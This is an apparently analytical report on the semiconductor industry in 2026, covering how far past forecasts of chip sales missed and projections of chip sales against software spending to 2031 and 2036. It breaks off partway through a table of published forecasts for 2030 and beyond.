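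Slow adoption of AI would be a serious problem for anyone who has paid for chips. A hospital or an insurer may need years to rewrite its procedures, retrain staff and settle who is responsible for mistakes. If a company took ten years to adopt AI, two generations of chips that last five years each would wear out before it reached its full spending. Software developers adopted AI early partly because programs can be tested, so their spending may be a poor guide to what other professions will do.

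The best reply is that AI developers' revenue has grown faster than almost any other company's, and that they could have earned more with more chips. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026. Patel said in March that a compute shortage was holding back its growth, so its revenue reflects limited supply as well as customer demand. Paying for the 2026 additions would also take less than 1 percent of the value of knowledge work, which companies could spend without reorganizing much.

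Growth has slowed since then. Anthropic's revenue rose about 150 percent from the first quarter to the second and 47 percent from the second to the third. If Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue grew 47 percent a quarter, it would reach $370 billion within a year. At 15 percent a quarter, it would take about two and a half years, which is half the working life of the chips, and someone would have to cover the shortfall until then.

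Limits on chip supply make slow adoption less risky for investors. When memory makers and ASML can't expand quickly, companies build fewer data centers than they want, and revenue has more time to catch up with spending. The greater risk comes in 2028, when new memory and logic factories begin producing in volume. If customers are still adopting AI slowly by then, a much larger supply of chips will depend on their spending.

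## How past forecasts of chip sales turned out

Chipmakers and data-center builders spend money years before their customers do, so they depend on forecasts of demand. Published forecasts of chip sales have been badly wrong in both directions. Errors are percentages of the eventual result, positive when the forecast was too high and negative when it was too low. The results come from WSTS, and the 2026 figure is its December estimate of $1,803 billion.

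### Downturns that forecasters missed

The four worst downturns in chip sales this century came in 2001, 2009, 2019 and 2023. The industry's main forecasters were still predicting growth for each of those years about six months or less before it began.

In November 2000, near the end of the internet boom, SIA forecast chip sales of $249 billion for 2001 and $319 billion for 2003, according to Semiconductor Digest's *SIA says chip market on target to exceed $200B mark in 2000* (2000). A few months later SIA gave up on its 2001 forecast because of an "inventory overhang", meaning too many unsold or unused chips, according to Semiconductor Digest's *2000 was a banner year for the semiconductor industry, SIA reports*. Forecasters then cut their numbers by much too little. The Register's *Chip sales to fall 14% in 2001* (2001) lists four forecasts current in early June, with predicted falls of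 12 to 17 percent. Vision Systems Design's *SIA reports $139 billion in sales for 2001 global chip market* (2002) gives actual sales of $139 billion, a fall of 32 percent.

The 2009 forecast took longer to fail. WSTS (2007) expected growth of 9.1 percent in 2008 and 6.2 percent in 2009, in what its chairman called a "generally healthy world economy". SIA forecast 2009 sales of $296.2 billion in November 2007 (Circuits Assembly), $283.2 billion in mid-2008 (CIOL) and $246.7 billion in November 2008 (Digital TV News, *SIA Forecast*, 2008). Actual sales were $226 billion. Late in 2008, forecasters were struggling to predict even that year's sales. Within a month, the research firm iSuppli went from predicting 3.5 percent growth to predicting a 2 percent fall (Computerworld, *Analysts predict global drop in 2008 chip sales*, 2008).

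WSTS (2018) forecast record chip sales of $490 billion for 2019. Three months later, WSTS (2019) cut that to $454.5 billion, which was still 10 percent too high. In June 2022, WSTS (2022) forecast sales of $680 billion for 2023. It still expected growth in August, but in November it forecast a 4.1 percent fall.

| Made | Forecaster | Target year | Forecast, $ billion | Result, $ billion | Error |
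|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2000 | SIA | 2001 | 249 | 139 | +79% |
| November 2000 | SIA | 2003 | 319 | 166 | +92% |
| June 2001 | WSTS | 2001 | 177 | 139 | +27% |
| November 2007 | WSTS | 2008 | 281 | 249 | +13% |
| November 2007 | WSTS | 2009 | 298 | 226 | +32% |
| November 2008 | SIA | 2009 | 247 | 226 | +9% |
| November 2018 | WSTS | 2019 | 490 | 412 | +19% |
| June 2022 | WSTS | 2023 | 680 | 527 | +29% |
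| November 2022 | WSTS | 2023 | 556 | 527 | +6% |

### Upturns, and the forecasts for 2026

Forecasters have also been slow to see recoveries. In November 2001 SIA forecast chip sales of $218 billion for 2004 (Vision Systems Design, *SIA forecasts chip market to total $218 billion in 2004*, 2001), within 3 percent of the actual $213 billion. By mid-2003 it had cut the forecast to $181 billion, partly because of the war in Iraq and weak corporate spending (Vision Systems Design, *SIA revises market outlook*, 2003), and this later figure was about 15 percent too low.

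WSTS's forecasts of chip sales were too low for both 2024 and 2025. In autumn 2023 it forecast $588.4 billion for 2024 and $654.7 billion for 2025 (SIA, 2024). It later raised the 2025 forecast to $687 billion (WSTS, 2024), which was still 14 percent short.

In December 2025, WSTS forecast 2026 chip sales of $975 billion. In February 2026, SIA expected about $1 trillion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor industry on track to hit $1 trillion in sales in 2026*, and the forecaster Semiconductor Intelligence expected 30 percent growth, to about $1,030 billion, according to Manners (2026), in *Semiconductor Intelligence forecasts 30% semi growth this year*. TechInsights forecast $1,047 billion. The four forecasts were within about 7 percent of one another, but each was more than 40 percent too low.

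The forecasters might have seen from first-quarter sales that $975 billion was too low. Companies sold $236.6 billion of chips in the last quarter of 2025, so quarterly sales had to average only 3 percent more than that to reach $975 billion. On March 6, WSTS (2026) still described growth "towards 1 trillion", but three months later it raised the forecast by more than $530 billion. WSTS日本協議会's *WSTS 2026年春季半導体市場予測について* (2026), a statement from the organization's Japanese council, explains that results up to March had far exceeded the assumptions made in December, and that forecasters now assumed the trend would continue. The raised forecast was still $292 billion short.

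| Made | Forecaster | Target year | Forecast, $ billion | Result, $ billion | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2003 | SIA | 2004 | 181 | 213 | −15% |
| November 2008 | SIA | 2010 | 265 | 298 | −11% |
| Autumn 2023 | WSTS | 2024 | 588 | 631 | −7% |
| Autumn 2023 | WSTS | 2025 | 655 | 796 | −18% |
| June 2024 | WSTS | 2025 | 687 | 796 | −14% |
| December 2025 | WSTS | 2026 | 975 | 1,803 | −46% |
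| June 2026 | WSTS | 2026 | 1,511 | 1,803 | −16% |
| August 2026 | Gartner | 2026 | 1,555 | 1,803 | −14% |
| June 2026 | WSTS | 2027 | 1,914 | 2,599 (newer forecast) | −26%, if the newer forecast is right |

The 2027 row compares two forecasts, so it doesn't yet measure accuracy. EconoTimes' *WSTS Sees Global Semiconductor Sales Near $2.6 Trillion in 2027* (2026) reports the newer one. A little over half of the $685 billion increase between them comes from a higher 2026 starting level, and the rest comes from expecting 44 percent growth in 2027 instead of 27 percent.

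### How large the errors are on average

WSTS and SIA usually forecast in the autumn, so their forecasts can be grouped by how far ahead they look. Several of SIA's were good. The growth rates it forecast in November 2002, given in Vision Systems Design's *SIA projects double-digit growth for global semiconductor sales*, came within about 3 percent for both 2003 and 2004. Its November 2005 forecast, given in Semiconductor Digest's *Chip sales to surpass $300B in 2008, says SIA* (2005), was within 1 percent for 2006 and 6 percent for 2007, but 24 percent too high for 2008.

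The averages below ignore whether a forecast was too high or too low. They use WSTS's autumn forecast for each year where one exists, and SIA's otherwise. The five-year figure comes from a McKinsey growth path.

| Looking ahead | Forecasts | Average error | Median error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of the current year | 7 | 2% | 1% | 5% |
| Next year | 10 | 19% | 11% | 79% |
| Two years | 6 | 13% | 10% | 32% |
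| Three years | 5 | 26% | 8% | 92% |
| Five years | 1 | 53% | – | 53% |

Two-year forecasts look more accurate than one-year forecasts only because none of the six two-year forecasts was for 2001 or 2026. Without those two years, the average one-year error falls to 9 percent. With so few forecasts, one large error can change any of these averages a great deal.

The ten years behind the average one-year error also include an unusually large share of downturns. Sales fell in five of them, whereas Hutcheson counts 13 chip recessions since 1963, or one every 4.5 years, in *The Case for a Mild Slowing in 2023*. The error in an ordinary year would probably be smaller than that average.

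Even so, the professional forecasters had little advantage over a simple rule. Assuming each year that sales would stay at the previous year's level would have produced an average error of 20 percent over the same ten years, compared with the forecasters' 19 percent. The forecasters did better in a typical year, with a median error of 11 percent against 15 percent, but they lost most of that advantage in 2001, when they predicted growth just as sales began to collapse.

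The first row of the table is more reassuring. An error of 2 percent in the December estimate for 2026 would be about $35 billion, and an error as large in percentage terms as SIA's in November 2008 would be about $90 billion. Neither would change the conclusion that chip sales passed software spending.

### The trillion-dollar forecasts

Forecasters have been predicting a trillion-dollar chip industry since at least 2000. That November, Wilfred Corrigan, who ran the chip company LSI Logic, presented the Semiconductor Industry Association's forecast and spoke of reaching the "$1 trillion goal in the next decade". Sales in 2010 were $298 billion. In 2021, an analyst at an industry symposium predicted that sales would reach $1 trillion in the early 2030s, according to SEMI (2021).

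McKinsey's *The semiconductor decade*, published in 2022, forecast annual chip sales of $1 trillion by 2030. It assumed growth of 6 to 8 percent a year from about $600 billion in 2021, price increases of about 2 percent a year, and a return to balance between supply and demand. At 7 percent growth, sales would have been $786 billion in 2025, about 1 percent below the $796 billion that WSTS later counted. At the same rate, they would be $842 billion in 2026, less than half the estimated total.

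*Will the Semiconductor Industry Reach $1T by 2030?* (McLellan, 2022) describes a talk by Michael Yang of the research firm Omdia. Yang thought $1 trillion was reachable, but he expected a dip within 12 to 36 months because chipmakers had announced more than 80 new factories and memory chips were already piling up. Sales did fall 8 percent in 2023. McLellan concluded that after a dip the industry would probably not reach $1 trillion by 2030, but it reached that level four years early.

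McKinsey's next forecast became outdated even faster. In January 2026 it put the industry at $1.6 trillion in 2030, with scenarios ranging from $1.1 trillion to $1.8 trillion. WSTS's estimate for 2026 is already at the top of that range. McKinsey's total should be the larger of the two, because its measure is wider and includes chips that companies design for their own use.

McKinsey had checked its forecast against planned factory capacity and capital expenditure. Those checks would show if the forecast required more chips than factories could make, but they are much less useful for spotting a jump in price. McKinsey expected memory to provide 31 percent of the industry's growth, which implies about $475 billion of memory sales in 2030. WSTS expects memory sales of more than twice that in 2026.

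### Forecasts for AI chips

Omdia forecast that sales of AI chips for data centers would grow from $78 billion "this year" to $151 billion in 2029. ICTbusiness' *AI to Drive Semiconductor Revenues Past $1 Trillion in 2026* does not date the forecast, but "this year" must be 2024 or earlier, since companies spent about $164 billion on accelerators in 2025. The market probably passed Omdia's 2029 figure four years early.

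Omdia's reasoning was sensible. Its analyst Alexander Harrowell pointed out that the biggest models had stopped growing and that models of a given size were becoming more efficient, which he called a headwind for investment. He also expected inference to become much more important. The growth in inference mattered more than the other two trends, because cheaper models led to far more use.

AMD, which competes with Nvidia in accelerators, has repeatedly raised its market estimates. In June 2023 it estimated that the market for data-center AI accelerators would be $150 billion in 2027, and in December 2023 it raised that estimate to $400 billion. In October 2024 it estimated $500 billion for 2028, and in November 2025 it estimated $1 trillion for 2030, though that last figure also covers ordinary processors and networking. None of these target years has arrived, but accelerator spending was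 already about $334 billion in 2026, so the first estimate is far too low and the second may be as well.

Bajarin (2026), in *In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough*, finds similar errors in other analysts' forecasts. A June 2023 model forecast $125 billion in sales of AI computing chips in 2027. Nvidia's data-center revenue, which also includes systems and networking, reached 60 percent of that in a single quarter of 2026. An August 2023 forecast of the world's advanced packaging capacity in 2025 was less than 40 percent of a later model's figure. Bajarin thinks analysts counted the chips needed to train models and missed the much larger demand from people and AI agents using those models.

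### Why forecasts go wrong

Most of the error comes from memory prices. WSTS's December 2025 forecast for 2026 was 71 percent too low for memory, 16 percent too low for logic chips and 8 percent too low for everything else. Memory accounts for $729 billion of the $828 billion total miss. Memory was also the main source of error when sales fell. In June 2022 WSTS expected memory sales to rise 18.7 percent that year, but they fell 15.6 percent. They fell another 28.9 percent in 2023, while sales of all other chips fell only 2 percent.

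Memory prices swing so much because high prices give every maker a reason to build, and the new factories often open late and all at once. A finished factory costs nearly as much to run half empty as full, so makers keep producing and prices collapse. SemiWiki's *The Semiconductor Market Downturn Has Started* attributes the 2019 fall largely to excess memory capacity. Gartner's *Forecast Analysis* (2024) reports that memory prices fell by nearly half in 2023, after an oversupply that lasted most of the year.

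Forecasters may understand all this and still be unable to time it, and the rules WSTS works under make the job harder. WSTS collects each member's view of the next four years, combines them statistically, and has the members' marketing experts agree on a consensus. But according to WSTS日本協議会, antitrust law forbids the members to discuss future prices or the balance between supply and demand. These are also the factors most likely to make the forecast wrong.

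Forecasters also stay too close to past growth and to their previous forecasts. In early 2001, just before the collapse, SIA expected the industry to return to its "historic 17%" growth rate, Semiconductor Digest reported. AMD's chairman, Jerry Sanders, said in November 2002 that the 2000 bubble had distorted the industry's long-run growth rate. If forecasters adjusted fully to each piece of news, their next revision would be as likely to go up as down. But the forecasts for 2001, 2009 and 2026 each moved in one direction several times in a row. The forecast for 2023 did too, until WSTS (2023) cut it to $515 billion, slightly below actual sales.

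Some apparent errors come from a change in what is counted. In July, Bajarin's firm, Creative Strategies, put 2026 chip sales at $1.79 trillion, which was within 1 percent of WSTS's December estimate and much closer to it than WSTS's June forecast. But the firm put memory at $550 billion to $570 billion, little more than half of WSTS's figure. Either it counts some memory as part of accelerators, or two large errors canceled out. AMD's estimates have a related problem, since a market that includes processors and networking is bigger than a market for accelerators alone, even if demand for accelerators hasn't changed.

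Many forecasters stand to gain from high forecasts. SIA represents chipmakers, WSTS is made up of them, AMD sells accelerators, and consultants and research firms sell to all of these companies. This may help explain why the autumn forecasts in the sample predicted only two of the five falls in annual sales, both after sales had started to weaken. But this incentive can't explain why forecasts for 2024, 2025 and 2026 were too low. AMD's first estimate for 2027 was also much too low, even though AMD had as much reason as anyone to exaggerate.

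### One extreme year

Chip revenue can more than double in twelve months, as it did in 2026. A forecast range based on the typical error of about 10 percent would have excluded both 2001 and 2026, so a realistic range has to be much wider. In *The Chip Insider's Strategic Forecast for 2025*, which predates the 2026 jump, Hutcheson puts average growth since 1995 at 6 percent a year, with 70 percentage points between the best year and the worst.

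A single year can change the calculated average growth rate a lot, but it is much less informative about long-run growth. Chip sales grew 5.6 percent a year from 2000 to 2025, and adding 2026 raises the figure to 8.7 percent. After a decade, sales would be about a third higher at the second rate than at the first.

Growth in chip sales slowed sharply after the booms of 2000, 2010 and 2021, but not after 2025. Sales rose 37 percent in 2000, then fell 32 percent, and did not pass the 2000 peak until 2004. They rose 32 percent in 2010. When the forecaster Mike Cowan's model then predicted growth of only 2.3 percent for 2011, SemiWiki called the figure "hilarious", but actual growth was 0.4 percent. Sales rose 26 percent in 2021 and 3 percent in 2022, then fell in 2023. After sales rose 26 percent in 2025, a forecaster relying on those three booms would have expected another slowdown, but sales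 then rose 127 percent.

Judging forecasters by one year is also risky. In *Semiconductor Growth Moderating*, Jewell (2022) gave Malcolm Penn of Future Horizons a prize for the best forecast of 2021. Penn had predicted 18 percent growth, and the actual figure was 26.2 percent. Jewell calls him a perennial optimist who usually forecasts more growth than others. Such a forecaster will tend to win in a boom and lose in a downturn, even if he is no better than others at predicting which is coming.

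## Projecting both industries to 2031 and 2036

Chip recessions have occurred roughly every four and a half years, so a projection to 2036 probably has to cover two of them. Analysts can project that far by extending past growth, adding up what factories will be able to make, working back from what buyers can pay, or capping the industry's share of world economic output. These methods rest on different assumptions, so analysts can use one to spot an unlikely result from another.

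### Extending past growth

Extending past growth takes only a starting figure, S, and a yearly growth rate, g:

sales after n years = S × (1 + g)^n

Analysts usually base the growth rate g on past growth. McKinsey finds that the chip industry grew 9 percent a year from 2014 to 2024. A high case of 20 percent a year is close to the growth Hutcheson calculates since 2019 and to McKinsey's newest forecast of 19 percent a year from 2025 to 2030.

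| Starting figure for chip sales | Yearly growth | 2031, $ trillion | 2036, $ trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $630 billion in 2024 | 9% | 1.15 | 1.8 |
| $796 billion in 2025 | 9% | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| $1,803 billion in 2026 | 9% | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| $2,599 billion in 2027 (forecast) | 9% | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| $1,803 billion in 2026 | 20% | 4.5 | 11.2 |

The starting year matters as much as the growth rate. Starting from 2026 instead of 2024 multiplies every later figure by 2.4. To reach the same $4.3 trillion in 2036, a projection from 2024 would need growth after 2026 to be 19 percent a year instead of 9.

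Even with 2026 fixed as the starting year, WSTS's revisions to its estimate of that year's chip sales would have changed the 2036 projection twice within twelve months. At 9 percent annual growth, sales in 2036 would be $2.3 trillion starting from its December 2025 forecast, $3.6 trillion from its June 2026 forecast, and $4.3 trillion from its December 2026 estimate.

PwC's *Global semiconductor industry outlook 2026* (September 2025) forecast steady growth of 8.6 percent a year, taking the industry to about $1 trillion in 2030. Sales passed that level within a year of the forecast.

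Projecting from a growth rate ignores what caused the growth. If 2026 sales are high because memory is scarce, growing them at 9 percent a year assumes that the scarcity will last. The rate also depends on the data source. WSTS's own totals rose from $336 billion in 2014 to $630 billion in 2024, or 6.5 percent a year. At that rate, sales would grow from their 2026 level to $2.5 trillion in 2031 and $3.4 trillion in 2036.

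Software is easier to extend because its growth has been steadier. Gartner's estimate of $1,464 billion for 2026 gives these results:

| Software growth a year | 2031, $ trillion | 2036, $ trillion | Chip growth needed to stay ahead in 2031 | Chip growth needed to stay ahead in 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 3.8 | 5.5% | 7.7% |
| 15% | 2.9 | 5.9 | 10.3% | 12.6% |

The chip industry starts out 23 percent larger than software. If chips grow 9 percent a year and software 10 percent, chips stay ahead until the late 2040s. With the same chip growth but software growing 15 percent a year, roughly its current pace, software overtakes chips again around the end of 2030. If chips grow 20 percent a year, they stay ahead at either software growth rate, and by 2036 the chip industry is 1.9 to 2.9 times the size of software.

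### Building up from factory capacity

Chip factories take years to build, so the quantity of chips is more predictable than their price. Analysts can measure that quantity by the area of silicon that wafer makers ship, then multiply it by revenue per square inch to get the industry's revenue.

1. Wafer makers shipped 12,973 million square inches in 2025, 5.8 percent more than in 2024, according to SEMI (2026), the trade association for chip equipment and materials companies.
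2. Shipments in the second quarter of 2026 were 7.4 percent higher than a year earlier, as SEMI (2026) reported in July. If the whole year grows at that rate, the total is about 13.9 billion square inches.
3. McKinsey expects the number of wafers to grow about 7 percent a year to 2030, according to 李, in *麦肯锡上调2030年半导体预测44%至2.3万亿美元，出货量几乎没变、全靠DRAM涨6倍*. At that rate, shipments reach 19.5 billion square inches in 2031 and 27.4 billion in 2036.
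4. Chip companies earned about $61 per square inch in 2025 and about $129 in 2026.

| Chip revenue per square inch | 2031, $ trillion | 2036, $ trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $61, as in 2025 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| $95, halfway between | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| $129, as in 2026 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

Wafer growth of 7 percent a year also fits plans for new factories. Yole Group's *The global race for semiconductor manufacturing dominance* projects capacity of 15.25 million wafers a month by 2031, counted as 300-millimeter wafers. The silicon shipped in 2025 was enough for about 9.9 million a month, which implies growth of 7.5 percent a year. The comparison is loose because factories rarely run full, and because Yole Group's study covers foundries and may leave out memory makers' own factories.

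The weak point is revenue per square inch, which more than doubled in one year. The average price of a chip has risen just as suddenly. Creative Strategies' *Memory's $200B Inflection* reports that it stayed between $0.31 and $0.44 for the 34 years to 2020, and projects $1.22 by 2030. The price has probably passed that already. Deloitte's *2026 global semiconductor industry outlook* estimates 2025 sales at 1.05 trillion chips. If unit sales grew 4 percent in 2026, the rate Creative Strategies uses, WSTS's revenue estimate implies an average price of about $1.65.

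Some of the increase may last, because newer chips take more work to make. Wafer prices used to fall during the first two years after a new process went on sale, by about 10 percent a year for the 28-nanometer generation. Prices for 3- and 5-nanometer wafers are now rising by 2 percent a year or more, 李 reports. That increase is far smaller than the jump in memory prices.

Spending on factory equipment may indicate what chipmakers expect. SEMI forecasts that they will spend $220 billion on equipment for making wafers in 2028, up from $117 billion in 2025, according to 商傳媒's *SEMI估全球半導體2030年突破2兆美元 AI需求成主要成長動能* (2026). The 2025 figure was 14.7 percent of chip sales. At that share, $220 billion would correspond to sales of $1.5 trillion in 2028, less than in 2026. Chipmakers may doubt that today's prices will last, or they may want more equipment than its makers can supply.

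Lithography doesn't rule out much higher sales. If half of the world's EUV machines made AI chips, they could make enough for about 100 gigawatts of data centers in 2030. The computing equipment for those data centers would cost $2.8 trillion at 2026 prices.

### Working back from what buyers can pay

A post in the investor newsletter techstock01 reverses the usual forecast and considers how much AI spending and revenue a $2.5 trillion chip industry would need in 2030. The earlier example of a business that pays Anthropic $100 allows a rough estimate. About $24 of that money reached a chip designer, and the cloud company's data-center costs were about $38, so chips made up roughly 63 percent of data-center costs.

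The calculation has three steps:

1. Subtract chips for everything other than data centers. IDC's forecast for 2030 implies about $0.9 trillion of these. Growth of 9 percent a year takes them to about $1.0 trillion in 2031 and $1.5 trillion in 2036.
2. Divide the remaining chip sales by 0.63 to get the capital expenditure on data centers.
3. Divide the same chip sales by 0.24 to get the yearly AI revenue that would pay for them if purchases stayed level.

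| Chip sales | Data-center chips, $ trillion | Capital expenditure, $ trillion | AI revenue needed, $ trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.5 trillion in 2030 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 6.7 |
| $2.8 trillion in 2031 (9% growth) | 1.8 | 2.9 | 7.5 |
| $4.5 trillion in 2031 (20% growth) | 3.5 | 5.6 | 14.6 |
| $4.3 trillion in 2036 (9% growth) | 2.8 | 4.4 | 11.7 |
| $11.2 trillion in 2036 (20% growth) | 9.7 | 15.4 | 40 |

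The estimate that 63 percent of capital expenditure goes to chips looks about right for 2026. 李 puts planned capital expenditure by the five largest cloud companies at about $800 billion, and 63 percent of that is about $500 billion. Gartner expects AI data-center chip sales of about $570 billion, and smaller cloud companies and other buyers could account for the difference.

The same five companies plan to spend $1 trillion in 2027. Their spending would then have to grow about 30 percent a year to reach $2.9 trillion in 2031, or about 54 percent a year to reach $5.6 trillion. *Chip revenues to reach $2 trillion by 2027* (Brown, 2026) reports that the four largest American cloud companies have raised their spending 48 percent a year since 2022. Those companies started from a much smaller base, though, and paid mostly with their own cash.

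The revenue column is harder to believe. It overstates what AI companies must earn while chip purchases are growing, because customers in 2031 will be paying for chips bought over the previous five years, when annual spending was mostly lower. If purchases of data-center chips rise steadily from $570 billion in 2026 to $1.8 trillion in 2031, the revenue needed in 2031 is about $5 trillion, not $7.5 trillion. In the 20 percent case, it is about $8 trillion, not $14.6 trillion.

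Even $5 trillion is far more than the whole software market in 2031, which would be $2.9 trillion at 15 percent growth. The chip and software projections therefore can't both be right unless most of the money for AI chips comes from outside software budgets. Companies would have to pay for AI out of what they now spend on wages, or advertisers would have to pay for much more of it. Five trillion dollars is about an eighth of the $40 trillion that Anthropic says knowledge workers generate, and the figure in the last row equals the full $40 trillion.

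This method moves the uncertainty from chip sales to AI revenue, which nobody can forecast well either. The 24-cent figure also depends partly on assumed margins. If AI companies spent 70 percent of their revenue on compute instead of 48 percent, 35 cents of each dollar would reach chip designers, and the revenue needed would fall by almost a third. Cheaper accelerators would also reduce the revenue needed, but they would reduce chip sales too.

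### When cheaper compute raises spending

Each new generation of accelerators makes compute cheaper, and whether that raises or lowers chip sales depends on how buyers respond. Economists measure the response with the *price elasticity of demand*, the percentage increase in the quantity that buyers want when the price falls by 1 percent. If the elasticity, e, stays constant, then

spending = a constant × price^(1 − e)

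A lower price raises total spending when e is above 1, which is the Jevons paradox, lowers it when e is below 1, and leaves it unchanged when e is exactly 1. The table assumes that the price of compute falls 30 percent a year, as the price of an H100-equivalent did between 2023 and 2025, and that nothing else changes.

| Elasticity | Spending after one year | Spending after five years |
|---|---|---|
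| 0.5 | × 0.84 | × 0.41 |
| 1 | × 1 | × 1 |
| 1.5 | × 1.20 | × 2.4 |
| 2 | × 1.43 | × 5.9 |

Spending on accelerators would grow 20 percent a year, the high case, with an elasticity of 1.5, and 9 percent a year with one of about 1.24.

Demand responds strongly to price when buyers have many uses that are almost worth paying for. A software company that runs an AI agent on its hardest bugs might run one on every bug if the price halved. Cloud companies' refusals to supply Anthropic also suggest that much demand is unmet. Demand responds less once buyers have covered their valuable uses, or when slow adoption rather than price holds them back.

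Research laboratories may respond weakly to cheaper chips for a different reason. If compute and researchers are poor substitutes, a laboratory can't save money by replacing people with chips. It will spend more on compute only if lower costs lead it to do much more research.

We can't infer the elasticity from the boom, because AI models improved while compute got cheaper. A good estimate would need a price change unrelated to demand, but demand caused the price increases of 2026.

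The elasticity could also fall as the industry grows. Compute was a trivial expense for most companies in 2022, so they could easily multiply their spending on it. A company that already spends a tenth of its budget on compute has to cut other spending to double that.

### If memory prices fall

Memory brings in 57 percent of chip revenue in 2026, and its price has roughly quadrupled in a year, so a fall in memory prices deserves its own scenario. 李 reports McKinsey's estimate that the price of DRAM is about 550 percent higher than past experience would suggest for the current growth in output. A complete return to that level would cut the price by 85 percent, but McKinsey doesn't expect so large a fall. It thinks supply could begin to catch up with demand around 2027 if expansion plans go well, and that prices would then ease but stay higher than usual.

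Forecasts for 2027 have moved the other way:

- In April, IDC expected memory sales of $790 billion.
- In August, Gartner expected $1,076 billion, and said that supply would remain tight as new capacity arrived.
- In December, WSTS expected more than $1.5 trillion, according to EconoTimes.

The scenario below reduces 2026 memory sales once, then assumes the whole chip industry grows 9 percent a year. The last two columns compare chips with software growing 10 percent a year.

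| Fall in memory sales | Chips in 2031, $ trillion | Chips in 2036, $ trillion | Chips ÷ software, 2031 | Chips ÷ software, 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 4.3 | 1.18 | 1.12 |
| 25% | 2.4 | 3.7 | 1.01 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 3.1 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| 75% | 1.6 | 2.5 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

If memory sales fall by slightly more than a quarter, software is the larger industry in 2031. If software grows at 15 percent, it is larger even if memory sales don't fall.

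Memory revenue falls by less than prices if buyers take more memory when it is cheaper. In 2023 prices fell by nearly half and revenue fell 29 percent, so buyers took at most about 40 percent more memory, an elasticity of roughly 0.5. The true elasticity may be lower, since a 40 percent increase in one year is hard to believe. It may also be higher, since demand for phones and computers was weak that year for reasons other than memory prices. At 0.5, a repeat of the 2023 price fall would be enough to make the two industries equal in size in 2031, and a return to 2025 prices would halve memory revenue.

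McKinsey's forecast appears to include a fall in memory's value after 2026. It expects memory to add about $560 billion to the industry's value between 2025 and 2030, reaching $790 billion to $870 billion in 2030, depending on how much of the 2025 market McKinsey counts. WSTS puts memory above $1 trillion in 2026.

Cheaper HBM would let AI developers buy more compute for the same money, so a smaller chip industry in 2031 wouldn't be evidence of slower AI progress.

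### Capping the share of world output

No industry can outgrow the world economy forever, so an analyst can estimate a ceiling on chip sales by multiplying the largest share of world output they could plausibly reach by a forecast of that output. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) projects world output of $126.3 trillion in 2026, $131.9 trillion in 2027 and $158.4 trillion in 2031, at market exchange rates. These figures date from April, but the IMF's 2026 growth forecast was still 3.1 percent in October, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

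The IMF doesn't publish a figure for world output in 2036. It forecasts growth of about 4.7 percent a year in dollars, including inflation, between 2027 and 2031. Five more years at that rate would bring output to about $199 trillion.

| Sales as a share of world output | 2026 | 2031 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, growing 9% a year | 1.4% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| Chips, growing 20% a year | 1.4% | 2.8% | 5.6% |
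| Software, growing 10% a year | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Software, growing 15% a year | 1.2% | 1.9% | 3.0% |

Chip sales were 0.6 percent of world output in 2024 and 0.7 percent in 2025, and their share more than doubled in 2026. On WSTS's forecast, it will reach 2.0 percent in 2027, almost as high as the 2036 share in the 9 percent case.

At 20 percent annual growth, chip sales would double as a share of world output about every five years and exceed world output in about 2057. Growth has to slow long before then. If chip sales can't exceed 2 percent of world output, they can reach at most $3.2 trillion in 2031 and $4.0 trillion in 2036. A 3 percent limit would allow at most $4.8 trillion and $6.0 trillion. Either limit rules out sales of $11 trillion in 2036.

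The choice of cap is the weak point of this projection. No economic principle keeps chip sales below 3 percent of world output, and sales would have passed a 1 percent cap set in 2024 within two years, even though that was well above the industry's share at the time.

Sales also overstate the industry's share of world output, which counts only value added. Applying the earlier estimate that about two-thirds of chip companies' 2026 revenue is value added would reduce the 5.6 percent to roughly 4 percent, still a very large share for one industry.

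AI could also make the world economy larger. The IMF expects real growth at market exchange rates to slow from 2.6 percent in 2026 to 2.4 percent in 2031, so it isn't assuming an AI boom. Two extra percentage points of growth a year for a decade would raise output in 2036 to about $240 trillion. The high case's $11.2 trillion of chips would be 4.6 percent of that, which would still be unusually large.

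### Published forecasts for 2030 and beyond

Forecasters have raised their figures for 2030 and 2031 throughout 2026. Yole Group's *Status of the Semiconductor Device Industry 2026* (2026), which uses data from the first quarter, gives $1.6 trillion for 2031. By September Yole Group expected $2.4 trillion, according to *Chip revenue heads to US$2.4 trillion on price, not volume, Yole says* (Chen, 2026). In that forecast, revenue nearly quadruples while the amount of silicon barely rises. The quadrupling must be measured from well before 2026, since $2.4 trillion is only a third more than WSTS's estimate for this year. The claim about silicon is also hard to reconcile with McKinsey's figure of 7 percent annual growth in wafers, which would mean about 50 percent more wafers in 2031 than in 2025.

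In July, Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president at TSMC, forecast a semiconductor market above $1.5 trillion in 2030, with 55 percent of it in high-performance computing (TechNews, *台積電：2030 年半導體市場將突破 1.5 兆美元*, 2026). Thomas Stammler of Zeiss, ASML's optics supplier, said that people in the industry were discussing $2 trillion or even $2.5 trillion (Kuo, *AI reshapes semiconductor growth curve; Zeiss eyes US$2.5 trillion market*, 2026). SEMI forecast more than $2 trillion (Focus Taiwan, *Global chip market to exceed US$2 trillion by 2030*, 2026).

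The only forecast here for 2035 is also the least clear, because its source gives two figures. *SEMI CEO sees US$3 trillion chip industry by 2035* (Liu, 2026) is an interview with SEMI's chief executive, Ajit Manocha. The headline gives $3 trillion, but the article's summary says Manocha called $2 trillion by 2035 "entirely achievable". SEMI already expected more than $2 trillion by 2030, so the lower figure is best read as a minimum.

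The last column of the table gives the yearly growth that would connect WSTS's 2026 estimate of $1.80 trillion with each forecast.

| Made | Forecaster | Year | Forecast, $ trillion | Main assumption | Growth from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | PwC | 2030 | about 1.0 | Growth of 8.6% a year | −14% |
| April 2026 | IDC | 2030 | 1.75 | Memory prices ease but stay above pre-AI levels | −1% |
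| First half of 2026 | Yole Group | 2031 | 1.6 | AI drives demand for processors and memory | −2% |
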